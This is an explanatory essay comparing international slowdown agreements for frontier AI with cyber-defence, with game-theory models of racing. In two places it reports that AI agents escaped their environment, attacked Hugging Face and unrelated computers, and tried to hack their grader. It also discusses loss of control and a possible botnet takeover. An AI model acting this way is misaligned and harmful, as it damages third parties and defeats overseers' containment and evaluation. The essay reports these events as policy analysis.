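# Slowing frontier AI by international agreement, compared with strengthening cyber-defence

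## The two responses and the terms of the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. These models write software, do research and, increasingly, find weaknesses in other people's computers. People who consider this dangerous disagree about the remedy. One response is for states to agree to slow frontier development, so that safety work has time to catch up. The other is to accept the pace of development and harden software, networks and AI companies against attackers who have strong AI.

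The idea of pausing AI development goes back at least to 2023. It gained support in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Critics replied that rivals would never keep such a deal and that the effort should go into security. Comparing the two positions requires a rough understanding of how a model is built, because each ingredient is something a treaty might limit or a thief might steal.

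### How a frontier model is made

Training an AI model takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The data are enormous quantities of text, pictures and audio, and the algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model.

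The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI model in stages. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with smaller, selected sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

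A cap on compute would limit only part of AI progress, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better algorithms and better data would keep raising capability under a cap. Developers can also follow a leader cheaply through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned one model this way for about $10,000, not counting the undisclosed cost of pre-training. Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it makes a lead harder to keep.

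A finished model is a very large file of weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". A company that finds a danger in a model kept on its own servers can patch the model or withdraw it. It cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, nor can it see how those copies are used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to switch off their safeguards, and that the best anti-tampering techniques can only make such retraining laborious.

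Open-weight models limit both responses. An international agreement would not take back models that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimates that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months, so defenders can count on only a short lead.

Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its full form, no human would need to help design the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures from the company's own work with its Claude models. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to get the same results faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours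 to reach 4 times. Anthropic is measuring its own product, and it concedes that counting lines of code overstates the gain. The speed-up is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a task with a fixed goal and a clear score, and Anthropic found that people were still better at choosing which research problems to work on. Full recursive self-improvement had not arrived when the company wrote this. By September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting to happen across the industry.

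If that is right, the speed of progress would depend less on how many good researchers a country has and more on how much compute it has. People would also have less time to understand each model before the next one appeared.

### Slowing down and hardening

A slowdown agreement is any deal between states that slows or halts the improvement of frontier AI. The modest proposals in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a much stricter proposal, a draft treaty that would control chips and restrict research to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Pacing falls between the two. It slows capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's version relies on embedded evaluators,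 outside inspectors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

All of these provide time, which helps only if someone uses it. Amodei grants that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to display the faults that researchers most needed to study. The models of 2026 do display them, so Amodei argues that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the danger.

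The defence-first response starts from ordinary computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker into software, and a patch is an update that removes it. In *Should you care about an "AI slowdown?"*, written for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) expects a slowdown to make little difference to this work. Bianco argues that nearly every recent model can already find a worrying number of vulnerabilities in old code, and that newer models add only a little. Many organisations still lack the basics: a list of the machines they own, control over who can log in, accounts with no more access than their users need, and networks divided into separate sections. In *Machine Speed is a lie*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech (2026), adds that automated attacks are not new. Hutchins stopped WannaCry, a self-spreading program that infected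 millions of systems in 2017, and argues that the defences that work against even the fastest attacks do not require AI.

This argument relies heavily on Bianco's claim that newer models add only a little. If each new generation of models brings a substantial improvement in attacking skill, the speed of frontier AI development matters to defenders. Controlled tests can check whether new models improve that much.

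Others on the defence side want defenders to get each new AI capability before attackers do, and are betting on the time in between, the defenders' head start. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and Anthropic concluded that the hard part of defence had moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Whether such tools help defenders more than attackers depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether the same effort achieves more in attack or in defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, left that question open.

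Many people want both responses. In the statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees ask for the option to gain time, partly to "develop security measures". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it, and counts AI among the best tools for defending against badly built AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States prepare verification measures with China and, in the same list, that Congress ensure companies can build data centres in America.

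The dispute is over which response should take priority, and which to rely on if the other fails. Some measures serve both. Protecting a leading company's model weights from theft is good defence, and it also protects an agreement, because a rival who can steal a frontier model does not need to break the rules to get one. In other cases the two responses conflict, because defenders who count on a head start over attackers want the next model soon, and a slowdown would delay it for them too.

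### What would make an agreement achievable

Whether a slowdown agreement is achievable depends on whether the parties can check compliance, whether each would gain by joining and staying, and whether they could conclude the deal in time.

Verification means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Its main purpose is to catch a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by one party beyond the agreed limit. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, but it also says that verification is difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many innocent uses. Research may be even harder to police, since much of it needs no large installation that an inspector could find.

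No world government exists to compel the United States or China to sign, so each will join and stay in an agreement only if it prefers the deal to having none. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' version of this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. Whether states face the same dilemma depends partly on what they believe. A government has much more reason to cheat if it expects the winner of the race to dominate the next century than if it expects the winner to lose control of its AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the risks from published weights cross borders and that nobody can reverse them, which gives states at least one shared interest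 to build on.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal model of two rival countries. In the model, cooperation can hold as long as each country's benefit from it at least equals the cost of enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. The country with less to gain therefore determines whether cooperation can hold. The model also suggests that a leader who pauses would stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead implies. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already done, and it has less left to pick up as the gap closes.

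An agreement to slow frontier AI faces two time pressures. First, the parties have to build the means of checking compliance before the danger arrives. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build up both equipment and trust, and adds, "We don't have that long." Second, once a pause is in force, a secret project can catch up faster as it gains computing power. Suppose that on the day the pause starts, such a project would need twelve months to match the frozen frontier with the chips it can hide. If it can hide twice as many a year later, the same job takes six months, and better algorithms shorten it further. This shrinks the response window, the time a country has to act after a breakout begins and before the advantage is decisive. If the other side needs eight months to notice and react, a pause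 that deterred cheating in its first year no longer does so in its second. Gan works through one example in which cooperation remains possible through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's inputs and is not a forecast, but the response window would shrink in any pause during which compute kept growing.

### The threats

Both responses have to address the same four threats: criminals using AI, hostile states using AI, theft of model weights, and AI agents that attack on their own.

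Criminals already have AI tools that are useful for attacks. The ransomware group Qilin, which locks up victims' data and demands payment, uses language models to write destructive scripts, according to the newsletter in which Bianco's essay appeared. A slowdown would delay better tools but leave Qilin the ones it has. The same is true of hostile states, with the complication that the states most able to attack are also the ones whose signatures an agreement needs. A government could comply with every limit on training new models and still use existing ones to break into foreign networks.

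Stealing the weights of a frontier model would give that model to someone who could not have built it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) urges developers to guard against theft by AI systems as well as by people.

An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Attacks that agents launch without being told to were hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The most serious form of this problem is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Treaties and threats of retaliation work on governments but not on such an agent. Strong networks can limit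 the damage it does, but they don't change its behaviour. Advocates of pacing want time to make that change.

All four threats operate through computers, which tilts the comparison somewhat towards defence. People who want a slowdown also fear AI-assisted biological weapons and economic upheaval, and a well-patched network is no help against either. Bianco acknowledges this and disclaims any expertise on bioterrorism or the balance of power. Even if cyber-defence succeeded completely, part of the case for slowing down would remain.

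### Why the evidence is indirect

No experiment can compare the same decade with and without a treaty. The worst outcomes have not happened, so their frequency cannot be measured, and by the time it can be, it may be too late to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose measures that fail or do harm, but if they wait for proof, the disaster may come first.

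The remaining evidence is of several kinds, each useful for a different purpose. Draft agreements show what the parties would have to settle, but not whether any government would sign. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. War games add human judgement under pressure, but the groups are small and the players have nothing real to lose. Engineers can test whether a method of checking chips works, but not whether a rival will let the inspectors in. The history of treaties is a better guide to that, because governments took real risks, although they were mostly bargaining over things easier to count than software. The conduct of companies and governments shows what they will do when they have to give something up, which their statements do not.

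For cyber-defence, controlled tests measure what a model can do to a known target under known conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how models behave in the real world. Records of actual attacks show real-world behaviour, but they are incomplete because victims often don't report attacks, and they cover only the models that attackers have had so far.

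## What the proposed agreements would require

Four detailed proposals differ in what a slowdown agreement might require of its members. The mildest, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would let training continue under closer supervision. Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, would have the US and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies (*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, AI Frontiers, 2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a US–China deal that delays superintelligence (AI much better than people at every kind of thinking) from 2030 to 2040. The strictest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would halt progress towards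 superintelligence until it can proceed safely, possibly for decades.

| | Amodei's steps | Whole-lab inspection | Plan A | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | AI companies, then democracies, then China as far as possible | United States and China | United States and China, then the rest of the world | Coalition led by the United States and China, open to all |
| Limits | Speed of capability gains; use of new models to build the next ones | Governments choose, for example AI-run research or post-training | A ceiling on capability, then a five-year pause | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored groups of chips, some research |
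| Who checks | Embedded evaluators and regulators | Inspectors from both countries | Each side, through declared compute and open research | Inspectors, a technical body and national intelligence agencies |
| After a violation | Government blocks the model | Export controls, sabotage, cyberattack | Threat to destroy compute on both sides | Sanctions, then cyberattack, then seizure or destruction of hardware |
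| End | Model by model | Open | 2040 | When safety conditions hold |

### Supervision at home and pressure on China

Amodei's September 2026 plan would first place evaluators inside every frontier company. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Some banking regulators already work alongside bank staff in a similar way. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist that the steps happen in this order.

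Two developments persuaded Amodei that it was time to slow AI development. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up its own development. Then, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Amodei thinks extra time is more useful now than in 2023 because the models of that year could not do this.

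In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American law, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making developers wait before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

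Yang's *Anthropic CEO: Unless the World Pauses Together, Neither Will We* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the proposed waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. One model could improve the next at most four times a year with a 90-day wait, and up to 26 times with a 14-day wait. Neither wait limits the size of each improvement, so the industry-wide limit would have to do that.

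In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum while leaving states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they cause. But Mowshowitz doubts that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk small, and thinks even Anthropic's standards fall far short.

Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. On 6 December, however, Amodei wrote that the United States should join a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, but put the chances of one at "very low", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Amodei considers a looser slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their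 own companies and hold China back with chip export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation. China might also restrain its companies for its own political reasons, and the two sides could negotiate narrow measures such as incident hotlines. Amodei has also welcomed Britain's effort to negotiate common principles, the proposed Manchester Compact.

Most of this requires no agreement with China, which makes it the easiest of the four proposals to start. It also means that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Export controls might extend that time, but they also give China a reason to distrust the country asking it to cooperate. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a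 danger on the scale Amodei describes needs governance beyond one democratic coalition. The institute would give a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, the power to certify dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

### Inspectors inside rival companies

Choussat and Khoja think the United States and China could start with methods that already exist. Under what they call whole-lab inspection, inspectors from both countries would enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could look at everything but could not change any of it. Most AI companies already keep such records for their own purposes.

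Governments would decide what to limit, starting with AI systems that do AI research on their own. Inspectors could examine the jobs using the most compute, cap the time an agent may work unsupervised, and stop AI systems from launching training runs or approving releases. Governments could also limit post-training by measuring how much it improves a model and refusing to allow deployment if the improvement is too large. Developers could still train models for approved purposes, such as medicine or resistance to misuse.

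Such access would expose each country's trade secrets to its main rival. The authors reply in AI Frontiers that these secrets are already easy to steal. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and spies can tamper with hardware before it arrives.

The proposal contradicts Amodei's, which relies on keeping weights and methods away from China. If secrets leak anyway, a lead is hard to hold and the United States loses little by accepting joint inspection. The better companies can protect their secrets, the longer the lead lasts and the more inspection gives away. Better cyber-defence would therefore give the United States more to lose by signing this particular agreement, even though it protects agreements in general from theft.

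Choussat and Khoja propose relying on deterrence if either country refuses or expels inspectors. The other country could cut off chip supplies, sabotage key suppliers, or corrupt training runs with cyberattacks like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They say much less about a milder and probably more common case, in which inspectors report a breach and the host government disputes it.

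### Plan A: a ceiling, a pause and a restart

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about a race to superintelligence. Plan A presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that the parties would verify the halt by restricting data centres to inference, which means running existing models. From 2030 to 2035, the parties cap AI at the level of top human experts. They then pause until 2040 to work on alignment and safety before building anything stronger.

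Throughout, each side can see all of the other's AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic commentary, treats this openness as the plan's main mechanism, because the parties would use it to decide what to regulate. It also weakens a motive for racing, since a company cannot profit much from a discovery it has to share. The authors accept that algorithms are hard to contain, so they want most of the permitted progress to come from larger training runs, which take place in data centres that governments can watch.

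The plan relies on a mutual threat to punish cheating. Each country could destroy the other's compute, but only if it accepted the loss of its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives plenty of detail about this stand-off and about making compute visible, but almost none about how the parties would make decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to keep agreeing on whether a given model was too capable, and threats to destroy data centres are a poor way to resolve disagreements about test scores.

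Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement criticised the plan's openness. One feared that researchers would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. This reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. One of the plan's authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them. Another commenter preferred to slow algorithmic progress by restricting the supply of chips, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years.

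### The MIRI treaty: a halt

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. By their estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would have prohibited both. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

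Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities. Outside these, nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, so chip monitoring alone could not enforce the approval rule.

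The treaty would also restrict research, because more efficient training methods could undermine its limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to escape monitoring, could match what a run at the 10²⁴ limit achieved at the start. A single invention can bring much of this reduction at once, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did when it cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

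The treaty would therefore ban research that advances general AI or undermines the treaty's monitoring, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Its authors expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the skills to do the banned research, few enough that interviews and whistleblowers could help with enforcement.

The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. A technical body could change the thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, though the council could object. Any state that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could still act against it if it then raced to build superintelligence.

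Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, but argue that the present course risks a worse abuse of power, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They considered relying on defensive technology instead. They accept that defenders may eventually be able to harden all critical networks, but expect attackers to have capable AI before then, and they doubt that defence can cope with biological weapons at all.

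The authors admitted in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. A newer difficulty is that they designed it on the assumption that governments would act before anyone trained a dangerous model. They write that once AI can substantially automate AI development, controls must cover running models as well as training them. Judging by Anthropic's figures on how much research work Claude already does, that point seems near, if it has not already passed. Controls on running models would affect everyday uses of AI and require more intrusive inspection than the treaty's main provisions.

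### How the limits would end

Amodei's limits would end one model at a time, once the company had taken the time to make that model safe and outside evaluators had confirmed that it was. This avoids a single momentous decision to restart, but evaluators would face commercial pressure over every release. Choussat and Khoja set no end point. They expect inspection to give the two countries many years to develop better ways of checking each other.

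Under Plan A, superintelligence would arrive in 2040 after a cautious decade spent solving alignment, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. The date therefore depends on that work succeeding. A date is easy to plan around, but every company and army would also know when to be ready for the race to resume.

Under the MIRI proposal, the halt would preferably end when certain conditions were met rather than on a set date. The world might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Leaders could add further conditions, such as a remedy for mass unemployment.

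These conditions fit the purpose of the treaty better than a date does, but whoever judges whether they have been met would have a stake in the decision. A country that expected to lead after the restart would tend to find the conditions satisfied early, while a country that was behind could keep finding reasons to wait until it caught up. The proposal leaves the exact terms open, and without an agreed test, a temporary halt could become permanent because the council never reached agreement.

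The halt could also end by accident. Plan A rejects a permanent pause largely because it expects the pause to collapse within years or decades and the race to resume, perhaps between more hostile governments. It also expects the risk from secret projects to grow the longer a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues likewise recognise that leaders might one day have to choose between trusting the treaty while a hidden project advanced and abandoning it to build superintelligence first. Even so, one of Plan A's authors conceded in the discussion of the announcement that a long halt might be the better plan.

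### Countries that stay outside

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, but Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years. The countries that slowed down would then have left the frontier to less cautious ones.

Non-member countries can weaken an agreement even without building superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that members could secretly move research to a non-member country, and that even a few emigrating researchers could make a large difference there. Companies in non-member countries could undercut those that pay to comply, which would give companies in member countries a reason to lobby for leaving. Members also have to monitor each non-member country, and this expense is heaviest for the first countries to join.

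The team's proposal would reward countries for joining and penalise those that stay out. Members would share computing clusters for beneficial uses and help poorer countries with the costs. They would ban imports of AI services from non-members, forbid their citizens to assist prohibited research anywhere, and pay former AI researchers to do safer work.

Above all, coalition members would withhold chips from countries that did not join. This is plausible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch their finest features. Chips already outside the coalition would gradually wear out or become obsolete. As examples of how to deal with countries that still held out, the team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. The sanctions are a discouraging example, since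 North Korea built nuclear weapons regardless.

At the rate assumed earlier, a non-member that already has 1,000 H100s, worth about $30 million at 2025 prices, could train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

A run of that size would probably cause little alarm under Amodei's plan, because the plan sets no fixed FLOP limit and the run would probably fall well short of the frontier. A non-member that approached the frontier would be more alarming. Export controls and limits on remote access to data centres can hinder it before its model exists. Afterwards, the democracies could use their own models for defence or relax their speed limits, but relaxing the limits would end the pacing.

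Whole-lab inspection would not cover the non-member. Records of chip sales might show where the 1,000 chips had gone, but so few could easily disappear among resales and smuggled shipments. Choussat and Khoja discuss sabotage as a response if the United States or China refuses inspection. It could also work against a third country, but they do not say who would decide to use it.

Plan A would help the non-member somewhat, because it could copy members' open research. Between 2030 and 2035 that might not matter much, since members would still be improving their models with far more compute. During the pause from 2035 to 2040, members would stop improving their models while the non-member caught up. The threat to destroy compute on both sides would also be a weaker deterrent to a country with only 1,000 chips to lose.

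The MIRI treaty is the only one of the four with explicit penalties for this case, but a month leaves little time to use them. Sanctions would have little effect before the training finished. To stop the run, the coalition would have to notice it early and move quickly to cyberattack or seizure, possibly against a nuclear-armed state, over a model that might be no more capable than ones anyone could already download. If it waited, the non-member could copy the finished weights to other places, and destroying the data centre would not remove those copies. In practice, the treaty would depend on keeping the chips out of the country, which would be difficult because 1,000 chips are few enough to lose track of.

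## Models and war games of racing, pausing and cheating

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can show which beliefs would make the United States and China prefer keeping a slowdown agreement to breaking it, but not whether the two governments hold those beliefs.

### When restraint pays

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses either a cautious pace or a fast one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gains more than the other, but if either goes fast, both risk a catastrophe.

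Suppose arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second 2. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to arrive first, so each can expect 6. If only one goes fast, it arrives first three times out of four. The table gives the expected result for each country, with Country A's listed first, at two levels of the shared cost.

| Choices | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
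| Both cautious | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A cautious, B fast | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| A fast, B cautious | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Both fast | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the shared cost is 1, Country A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 5, although both would get 6 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise to slow down would not change the outcome because each country would still do better by breaking it.

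When the shared cost is 3, going fast against a cautious rival brings 5, less than the 6 from also being cautious. Going fast is still the better reply to a fast rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. Both sides being cautious and both going fast are equilibria, because neither side can do better by changing course alone. With these numbers, a country should be cautious only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

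The switch comes when the shared loss exceeds the extra prize a country can expect from going fast. Here the extra prize is 2, because going fast raises the chance of arriving first by 25 percentage points and first place is worth 8 more than second.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses the same switch in terms of the probability of disaster. In its model, neither side gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, the winner gains as much as the loser loses, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable once the chance of disaster passes 10%, because at that point a 90% chance of gaining 1 balances a 10% chance of losing 9. The threshold is 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

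Fear of losing the race does not affect this threshold, since a country that trusts its rival to stop does not expect to lose. But it does affect how much trust each side needs. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of disaster is 11%, each country must be about 90% sure that the other will stop. If the risk is 20%, being 44% sure is enough. The more a government worries about disaster, the less reliable inspection has to be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues on this basis that verification could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

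Katzke and Futerman also argue that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, is a reason not to race. If it would bring that advantage, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of an AI that can defeat any army would be catastrophic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing also makes the other side more likely to race.

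A government that fears losing control of superintelligence may still build it. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. An agreement would change its decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

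The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that any agreement could do this. In a passage quoted in the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, he argues that a country a few months behind might stay behind for ever, so the temptation to break out would be too great. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which a country that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. Even a much worse catastrophe therefore gives it no additional reason to wait. The disagreement is about whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer. It does if the rival also stops, which depends on what the rival believes.

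The examples so far treat the countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one of them a lead. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts, and that pausing removes the risk. When the winner gets everything and technological uncertainty is low, their formulas imply that two evenly matched countries will each pause if the other does, provided they think a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If they think it is about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races.

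Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides behave alike. Once the ratio reaches about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower does not pause until the ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The country that is behind is therefore harder to persuade to join an agreement.

A smaller advantage from winning would help. If the losing country could expect to get 30% of the value of a safe victory, the figure of 1.6 for evenly matched countries would fall to 0.8.

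### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. More surprisingly, it also grows when the teams know more about each other, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found this pressure to cut corners.

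In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied races between countries, varying what each country knows about the other's abilities and how decisive victory would be. Roussel and colleagues cite both this paper and the 2013 model as agreeing with them that a smaller winner's advantage leaves more room for restraint.

Inspection could help a treaty work even if information about rivals' progress makes races more dangerous, because inspectors also learn whether a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms developing a technology that could destroy both their businesses. Each firm can stop, but only permanently. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If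 firms are slow to find out, one that stops lets its rival gain too much in the meantime, so both may keep going until disaster strikes.

If each firm thinks the other is probably reckless and will never stop, both race to disaster even when neither is reckless. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, the temptation to wait can prevent an otherwise possible early stop.

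Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models something closer to pacing, because the firms can adjust their speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. At low levels of danger, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high levels only pacing is.

Suppose, in this model, that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research can keep up with 60% of full speed. Pacing then means giving up 4 percentage points of growth a year. Both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a risk equivalent to a constant chance of at least 4% a year of losing everything. Each must still resist pulling ahead, which is harder when there is a delay between building a model and revealing it, because a firm can build a larger lead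 before its rival responds. This supports Amodei's case for embedded evaluators, who would see models before release. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, although the firms in their models care only about profit.

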